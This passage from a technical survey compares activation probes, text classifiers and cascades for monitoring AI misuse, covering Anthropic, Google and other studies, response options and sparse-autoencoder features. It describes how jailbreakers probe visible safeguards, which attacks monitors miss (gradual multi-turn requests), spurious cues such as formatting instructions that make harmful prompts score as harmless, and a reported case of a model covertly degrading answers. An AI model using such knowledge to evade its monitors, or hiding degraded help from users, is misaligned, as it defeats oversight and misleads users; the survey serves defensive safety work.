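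In Anthropic's 2025 work on classifiers that need little computation, Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes with text classifiers of several sizes, all trained on the same synthetic prompts about biological weapons. They scored the monitors only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the lower rates. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them from people who had attacked an earlier set of classifiers. The exponential moving average probe did slightly better than a text classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computation, and worse than one that needs 9%. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier, which needs 0.6%. Retraining the main model's last layer as a classifier worked best among the low-computation methods, slightly beating a text classifier that needs 25%.

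The probes and text classifiers were trained on the same data, so this is a fairly clean test of how much accuracy a developer loses by using a probe. It showed that, in early 2025, a simple probe could replace a small text classifier but not a large one.

### Probes against fine-tuned classifiers

Anthropic's later probe, which reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, came closer to matching a strong text classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared it with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third its size. They tested all three on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers (people hired or paid bounties to attack a system) tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They excluded every red-teamer whose exchanges were used in training.

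To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They measured the share of attacks that got a harmful answer past each monitor. This attack success rate was about 1.4% for the probe, which was lower than for the smaller text classifier and slightly higher than for the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

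The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. All three had the same false positive rate on WildChat, but most WildChat conversations aren't about chemistry or biology. A university laboratory using Claude could therefore see noticeably more false alarms from the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't give the size of the difference, so it's hard to judge how much this would matter.

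### Different mistakes

Although the probe and the Haiku classifier had similar error rates, they tended to disagree about which attacks looked most suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation. Each monitor ranks the same n attacks from least to most suspicious, and d is the difference between the two ranks for one attack:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

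A Spearman rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose one text classifier ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 0.9. A probe that ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 has squared differences that add up to 14, so its correlation with the first classifier is 0.3. In Anthropic's data, the correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers.

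Two monitors together can catch more attacks than either one alone if they miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are statistically independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they miss the same attacks.

A low correlation isn't enough by itself, since a monitor that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero with everything. The better evidence is what happened when the researchers combined the monitors by averaging their logits:

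z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

At a 0.1% false positive rate on WildChat, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. They also beat the two text classifiers together, which cost more to run. The researchers chose the weighting, α, on the test data, so the result is slightly inflated, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

In the 2025 Anthropic experiments, screening prompts with a low-compute monitor sometimes made the overall system slightly more accurate than its most compute-intensive classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, because the monitor cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. Google's team also got lower error by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash-Lite than by using the language model alone.

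The reason the mistakes differ is less clear. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't use. But some of the difference may arise because the probe reads a different model from the ones behind the text classifiers. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, the model the probe reads, would be a useful comparison.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

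Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most detailed published comparison on prompts. The text classifiers were Gemini models given written instructions but no training for the task. The team tried eight other sets of instructions, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

The harmless test prompts included ordinary coding requests, long prompts padded with whole code repositories, and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The attacks were short requests, requests buried in up to a million tokens of code, and conversations that became malicious over several turns. These are the results outside the jailbreak tests, which used prompts designed to get around safeguards:

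| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Security, short | 14% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Security, several turns | 20% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
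| Short | 9% | 16% | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| Long | 6% | 13% | 3% | 88% | 99% |
| Several turns | 14% | 21% | 26% | 36% | 63% |
| **Weighted error, including jailbreaks** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 6.18% |

The selected probe, which takes the maximum of rolling means, misses far fewer long attacks than the other two probes. It is still weak on conversations that turn malicious gradually. Unlike the language models, the probe needed training examples, and only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were conversations of this kind, which may explain the weakness.

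Some of the test sets were small. All the published false positive rates for security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests the set had 61 conversations. Flash's 20% and the selected probe's 11% would then differ by only five conversations.

The weighted error combines the different kinds of mistake into one number. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on security questions. Their reasoning was that attacks are rare, so a monitor should almost never flag an ordinary user, but can occasionally flag a security question. The published figures fit this formula, with each rate averaged over the test sets of its kind:

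weighted error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 5 × missed attacks + 2 × security false alarms) / 57

Flash's weighted error is (50 × 0.50% + 5 × 11.5% + 2 × 16.9%) / 57 = 2.04%. The selected probe raises fewer false alarms than Flash on security questions, but about twice as many on ordinary prompts, where false alarms are weighted 25 times as heavily. It also misses more attacks on average. Leaving out the jailbreak tests lowers the weighted errors of Flash, Pro and the selected probe but doesn't change their ranking.

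Kramár and colleagues write that one probe, a version of their selected design that takes a plain maximum at run time, outperforms all the language models, but their results table contradicts this. The probe's error in the table is 2.50%, which is worse than both Gemini Flash and Pro. It beats only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, which has an error of 3.71%.

The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5 and includes those results in an appendix. With the old weights, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe in the disputed sentence has an error of 0.95%, still slightly higher than Pro's. So a developer who cares mainly about false alarms on ordinary prompts might reasonably prefer the selected probe, while one who cares more about missed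 attacks would prefer Flash. However, the confidence intervals for most of these monitors overlap, so neither ranking is certain.

### Agents and model outputs

Alfano and colleagues went beyond prompts and tested their probe on long sessions with AI agents, including what the model itself wrote and did. They compared it with three open language models, to which they gave a written policy on cyber misuse. They set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then kept the thresholds fixed for all the tests. Kimi K3 caught the most harm of the three text classifiers in the agent sessions:

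| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless real coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding which chunks of a session are harmful, which helps a responder searching a long session. Some of its lead comes from flagging more chunks overall, both harmful and harmless, but it also ranks harmful chunks above harmless ones more reliably. Its ranking score over false positive rates up to 10% is 0.88, compared with 0.78 for Kimi K3.

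The probe and the best text classifier, GLM-5.3 Flash, are nearly equal on the easier question of whether a session contains any harm. The difference is larger at a stricter threshold meant to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, where the probe caught 80% of harmful sessions and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 73%.

The probe's lead was larger on the model's own conduct than on user requests. It caught 92% of the chunks in which the model gave harmful help, compared with 68% for Kimi K3. For harmful requests, the probe caught 95% and Kimi K3 caught 85%. The other two text classifiers also did much worse on the model's conduct than on requests.

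On single requests outside an agent session, all three text classifiers ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more reliably than the probe at low false positive rates. They also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, of which the probe flagged about 18, Kimi K3 flagged one, and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. However, the text classifiers judged each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token and so had many more chances to raise a false alarm. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, GLM-5.3 Flash's actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

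None of these text classifiers had any training on the task, whereas the probe learned from over a million labelled chunks. The labels came from a language model that answered a series of questions about each chunk, while the text classifiers got only one call per chunk. The experiment therefore shows that a specialised probe can beat a general-purpose text classifier at far lower cost, but not that it would beat a text classifier fine-tuned on the same labels. Anthropic's test was closer to that second comparison.

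Gao argues that a text classifier with unlimited computing power could do at least as well as any probe. A model computes its activations from the text it has processed, so they can't contain information about the outcome that isn't already in that text, and the classifier could reproduce them. The advantage of a probe is practical, since it reuses work the main model has already done.

Gao's experiments suggest that adding activations to a text-based monitor helps with some tasks and not others. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, a simple word-based monitor caught 38% of cases, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. Activations also helped predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, but they made no useful difference in predicting whether an agent would obey a planted instruction. In the planted-instruction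 test, with thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate, the text-based monitor caught 58% of cases, the probe 53%, and the two together 58%. This text-based monitor included forecasts from a larger language model, so it was a stronger baseline than the word-based one.

### Why results from different studies don't line up

Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate can't be compared directly with the 3% of long attacks that Google's probe missed, or the 6% of harmful sessions that Reflection AI's probe missed, because the figures come from different thresholds. Any monitor can miss less if its operator accepts more false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues changed the weight of a missed attack from 1 to 5, the new threshold for their selected probe cut its misses on short attacks from 17% to 9% but raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

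Setting two monitors to the same false positive rate helps only if the harmless traffic is the same too. Alfano and colleagues applied one probe with one pair of thresholds to harmless traffic from several sources:

| Harmless traffic | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Synthetic sessions from automated attack testing | 2.5% |
| Sessions from deployed models | 6.9% |
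| Cybersecurity conversations from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Agent sessions from Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is uncertain because there were few harmless sessions, but the overall range is wide enough that a developer would expect very different workloads from the first and last rows. Even careful calibration can fail when the traffic changes. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on one group of agent tasks, but the rate was 19% to 20% on other tasks in the same benchmark.

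Studies also report false positive rates over different units, such as chunks or sessions, and the same monitor looks much better when the rate is per chunk. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate per chunk has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session of ten independent chunks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). In practice the chunks within a session aren't independent, so converting one rate into the other requires the original data.

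Finally, some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless within harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, and many seemed to contain harm that the language model that labelled them had missed. More careful labelling could therefore lower the measured false positive rate of the same probe.

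A developer choosing between a probe and a text classifier has to test both on its own traffic, using the same labels and counting errors in the same unit, such as messages or conversations. A large service needs a very low false positive rate, and measuring one takes thousands of harmless conversations from the users the monitor will watch, including the chemists and security engineers whose work looks most like an attack.

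## Screening live traffic in two stages and deciding what to do

Developers can use a probe and a text classifier together. The probe takes so little compute that it can check every exchange and send only the doubtful ones to the classifier. This arrangement, called a cascade, automates the first round of triage. The operator then has to decide what to do about the exchanges it flags.

### Two thresholds, three outcomes

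Kramár and colleagues tested cascades in which a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash passes some prompts to a language model for a second opinion. Each cascade has a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂, and the probe's score p determines what happens to the prompt:

- p ≤ t₁: let it through
- t₁ < p < t₂: ask the language model and follow its verdict
- p ≥ t₂: flag it without asking

Almost all the cost comes from the middle band. If the language model reads a share d of the prompts:

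average cost per prompt = cost of the probe + d × cost of the language model

To see how the thresholds trade cost against error, suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the probe scores them as follows:

| Probe score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 9,000 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 800 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Above 0.8 | 20 | 68 |

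Suppose also that the language model wrongly flags 5% of the harmless prompts it reads and misses 10% of the harmful ones. Four possible arrangements then give these results:

| Arrangement | Prompts the language model reads | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, flagging above 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Cascade with thresholds 0.2 and 0.8 | 910 | 64 | 5 |
| Cascade with thresholds 0.2 and 1 | 998 | 45 | 12 |
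| Language model alone | 10,000 | 495 | 10 |

The first cascade raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than the probe or the language model alone. The probe is nearly always right when its score is extreme, and the language model can't misjudge the 9,000 easiest prompts because it never receives them. Raising the upper threshold to 1 means the probe can't flag anything on its own. That removes some false alarms, but it also lets the language model overrule correct flags. Lowering the bottom threshold might catch the last two attacks, but the language model would have to process many more harmless prompts.

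Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests. Their cascade had its lowest weighted error when it deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. Deferring more prompts increased the error. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash, which corresponds to deferring roughly 2% of prompts if they are of average length, already had a lower error than Flash. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's thinking tokens.

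However, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The team also picked the best setting using the test data, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. The results are good evidence that a cascade can match a language model with a small fraction of the compute, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate. They also come from test prompts, so they don't show how much real traffic a cascade would escalate.

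### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It handles each exchange in these steps:

1. A linear probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model works and keeps a moving average of its logits.
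2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the reply goes out as normal.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the conversation so far to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two logits: z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.
5. If the combined score exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses the request.

The first stage has no upper threshold, so the probe can't block an exchange by itself, but its logit carries 55% of the weight in the final decision. Suppose the final threshold is a logit of 0 and the probe's logit is +2, which contributes 1.1. The system then clears the exchange only if the text classifier's logit is below −2.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 92% that the exchange is harmless. If that probability is only 73% (a logit of −1), the total is 0.65 and the system refuses.

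OpenAI's biology safeguards, which Cunningham and colleagues mention for comparison, use a simpler first stage, a fast classifier that checks whether the content relates to biology. Such a filter would escalate a student's homework on cell division, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect harmful exchanges.

The production system needs about 40 times less computation than Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier, which read everything. Only part of this saving comes from the probe. These are the figures relative to the previous generation of classifiers:

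| System | Relative computation |
|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade with a small text classifier as its first stage | 27.8 |
| Production cascade with a probe as its first stage | 3.5 |

An updated exchange classifier and more efficient software account for a factor of three between the second and third rows. The probe then reduces the figure from 27.8 to 3.5. In the older cascade, the small text classifier read all the traffic, which took about 77% of the computation, and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The probe removes nearly all of that 77% and escalates only 5.5% of exchanges. These two changes are enough to explain the whole saving, since 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

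The live figures come from a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that works out as:

| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| The probe lets the exchange through | 945,000 |
| The probe escalates it and the second stage clears it | 54,500 |
| The probe escalates it and the second stage flags it | 500 |

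The second stage clears about 99% of what the probe escalates. At five minutes per case, a person would need about 4,600 hours to review everything the probe escalates, but 42 hours to review the final flags. A probe set this sensitively is useful as a filter for another classifier, but it would escalate too many cases for a human team to review.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged, which includes correct flags. Anthropic's blog post instead calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, because false flags can't outnumber total flags. But if only ten queries in a million were harmful, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false alarms. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

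Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. It compares the production system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The drop is only about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the newer study, which had a rate of 0.073%. The production system also flags somewhat more traffic than the cascade without a probe, which had a rate of 0.036%. A shadow deployment doesn't refuse anyone, so it can't show how attackers or frustrated users would rephrase their requests after a refusal.

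### What a score leaves out

After the monitor flags 500 exchanges, responders still have to determine which are incidents. The monitor's score measures how strongly an exchange resembles the harmful examples in the training data, so ranking alarms by score puts the most obvious cases first. A clumsy request for something widely available could score 0.99, while a careful request for something much more dangerous scores 0.7.

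Severity often depends on facts outside the conversation. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that attackers could use to get help with hacking. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other attackers could find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

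Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before other tools were able to would have been severe, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A probe run on the same conversation with the same model would give the same score in both cases.

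Intent is also hard to judge from a score. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester's requests can look identical to a criminal's. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), low-risk dual use, and benign use. Whether high-risk dual use is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. Neither activations nor text can show whether a user who claims to have permission really does. Anthropic therefore intends to block these requests on its Claude Fable 5 model until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

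A responder also has to know whether alarms share a cause. Five hundred flags might come from one attacker trying 500 variations, from one company's app whose standard instructions happen to trigger the monitor, or from 500 unrelated people. The operator might ban an account in the first case and adjust the monitor in the second. To distinguish these cases, the responder has to compare exchanges across accounts and over time. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and its other most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

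The person whose account triggered the alarm may be the victim of an attack. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the safety checks also cover files, web search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If an outsider had planted instructions in a web page, banning the user's account would be the wrong response.

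A human reviewer would therefore need much more than a score:

- the conversation, with the highest-scoring passages marked
- the separate scores from the probe and the text classifier
- the source of the flagged text, such as the user or a file
- a record of which parts of the reply reached the user and which actions an agent took
- recent alarms on the same account and similar alarms on others

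A probe can supply the marked passages, and the rest comes from the text classifier, ordinary logs and account records.

Published accounts of this kind of review give few details. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the retained conversations and deletes the conversations after 30 days in almost all cases. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions analysing patterns of misuse after the fact and announces a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. None of these posts reports how many alarms people read, in what order, or how often they overturn the classifier's decision. The posts are evidence that review takes place, but they don't show whether activation scores make it faster or more accurate.

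### Choosing a response

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways, and some of them do much less damage when the alarm is false:

| Response | What it stops | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | Any further text from the model | The user gets no answer | Attackers learn what triggers the monitor |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Use of the stronger model's abilities | The user gets a poorer answer | The weaker model may still be able to help |
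| Halt an agent | Further actions | A task stops halfway | Earlier actions stay in place |
| Queue for human review | Nothing straight away | Reviewers' time and some loss of privacy | The harm may happen before anyone looks |

The response affects where the operator should set the threshold. Suppose the monitor's score p is an accurate probability that an exchange is harmful, a missed attack costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring it is larger:

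p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. A milder response justifies a much more sensitive monitor. If the operator answers with a weaker model instead of refusing, and this makes false alarms a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, provided the weaker model can't do the harm.

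Combining responses can offset some of their weaknesses. For example, a service could pause an agent before its next command and queue the case for a person, who decides whether the agent should continue. This works best when alarms are rare, because a paused agent can't do any work for its owner until someone reviews the case.

### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used fallback on a large scale when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that Fable 5 adds new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

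The system card shows that the cybersecurity safeguard reads activations. A probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a separate language model classifier, and the two together determine whether to block. This is essentially the design Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5. For a public contest against similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to train another probe on that model's activations. When it introduced the other new classifiers, the company described the topics they cover but not how they work, so it's unclear whether any of them read activations.

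After an alarm on Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or choose another model. API developers get a refusal with a category attached, unless they have set up a fallback.

The fallback is safe only if Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous than Fable 5. Anthropic tested this on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Falling back therefore removes most, but not all, of the hacking ability, so Opus 4.8 needs its own safeguards.

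Timing matters more for agents. In another test, ExploitBench, the model has up to 300 turns to build attacks on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Some of those turns may have been harmless preparation, such as reading the code. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked responses. But an agent inside a company's network could change a lot in 27 turns, and switching to Opus 4.8 wouldn't undo those changes, so a responder would still need a log of what the agent had done.

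### The safety margin and the complaints

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary still reaches only low-risk material. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available, although it knew this would frustrate users.

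Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw Fable 5 fall back during about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark contains more hard science than most people's conversations do.

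These rates are far higher than the 0.05% from the Sonnet 4.5 test partly because they are measured per session, and a session contains many exchanges. If a session had 20 independent exchanges and a 5% chance of at least one fallback, the rate per exchange would be about 0.26%, or five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate. The Fable 5 classifiers also cover many more topics. The published rates combine all the classifiers, so they don't measure the activation probe on its own.

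Users soon reported being affected by the margin. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports security researcher Matt Suiche's complaint that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Osmani, a software developer, lost access to Fable 5 partway through work on a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. These cases don't establish a rate, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, still describes a wide margin for cybersecurity, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

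False alarms can also cost users money. By September, Anthropic was charging for requests that some classifiers, including the biology one, blocked before the model had written anything. The company did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it charged only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

### The reversal on hidden safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 also gave less effective answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and users couldn't see that this was happening. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which lists the methods as altering the prompt, steering the model's activations, or using a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of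 organisations.

Researchers and developers objected to the hidden response within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics thought it broke a basic expectation that a tool should do what users ask or tell them it won't. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden response with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It updated the system card on 11 June, two days after launch.

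In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that it hid the response because users can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows that the last attempt triggered the classifier, and can keep changing the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this probing, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers get less feedback.

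But hiding the response also affects people whose requests never trigger it. As thezvi argues, users who know that Fable 5 may secretly give worse answers can suspect sabotage whenever its machine learning advice looks odd. He thinks a visible fallback would be less disruptive even if it happened ten times as often. The case against hidden degradation seems even stronger for incident response. A customer who gets poor answers needs to know whether the cause is their own prompt, a serving fault or a safeguard, and hiding the safeguard makes that much harder to find out.

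## Monitors built on sparse autoencoder features

A reviewer who sees a probe score of 0.97 knows that the conversation resembles the harmful training examples, but not in what respect. If the classifier is instead trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the reviewer can find out by checking which features raised the score. Researchers disagree about whether such a classifier detects harm better than a plain probe, and most published comparisons favour the plain probe.

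### From activations to labelled features

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from the active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation h:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

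Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the directions, the weights wᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds a penalty, scaled by λ, for every active feature. Activating a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second, so most features stay at zero for any given token.

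Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, for phone numbers, Japanese text and cooking. For a token with activation (2.5, 0.2), the encoder computes 2.0 for phone numbers and 0 for the others. If the phone-number direction is (1, 0) and c is zero, the rebuilt activation is (2.0, 0). One named feature has replaced two unexplained numbers, but a classifier that reads only the features can't use the remainder, (0.5, 0.2).

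Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an OpenAI SAE on about 144 billion tokens. It had 512,000 features and kept only the 64 most active.

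An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers usually have a language model name them. They show it passages in which a feature is active and ask what the passages have in common. To check the label, they give a model new passages and ask it to predict from the label how active the feature will be in each. In a set of research notes published by Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues score a label by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

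To train a classifier on whole conversations, developers often take each feature's highest activation across the tokens. They keep the features whose averages differ most between harmful and harmless examples, then fit a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with about 1,000 features. For detecting harassment, ten features were competitive when training data was plentiful.

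### What features could add to an alarm

Each feature's contribution to the score is its activity times its weight, so the software can list the largest contributions beside the alarm. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), also trained small decision trees to recognise prompts about biological weapons. A simplified tree used three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. A reviewer could follow that tree in seconds. But the trees were less accurate than logistic regression, and they show only why the alarm was raised, not why the model gave its answer.

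Readable features can also reveal that a classifier has learned a spurious correlation. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature strongly lowered the harm score whenever a prompt contained instructions for academic formatting, such as a word limit. In the synthetic training data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. The team added each of three formatting requests separately to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier and a plain probe trained on the same data both then scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. A developer who deploys a plain probe might therefore still want an SAE to test it.

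Smith and colleagues had a similar experience. One of their best features for separating harmful and harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training anything else. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that plain probes can reveal such flaws too. An SAE feature led them to notice that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human-written texts tended to end in a space. They then ran a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without the SAE, although the SAE made it easier to find. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that classifiers of malicious prompts can learn dataset shortcuts even when they use SAE features.

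Features might also help responders work out which alarms share a cause, since flagged conversations from the same attack or app may activate the same unusual features. This is plausible but mostly speculative. Grouping the conversations by their text might work just as well and wouldn't require an SAE.

### The Rakuten deployment

The best-documented production use of SAE features is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that the company can remove them before further processing. Goodfire calls it the first known enterprise use of SAEs for language model guardrails. Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

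The monitor reads activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model that runs alongside the agent's own model and processes the same message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE converts the layer 12 activations into 32,768 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these features to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal detail or as none. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifiers entirely on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then tested them on real messages from Rakuten.

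Goodfire reports most of its comparisons as F1 scores or recall. Recall is the share of personal details that the monitor finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Alternative | How the feature probe compared |
|---|---|
| The same Llama model, prompted as a judge | F1 of 96%, against 51% for the judge |
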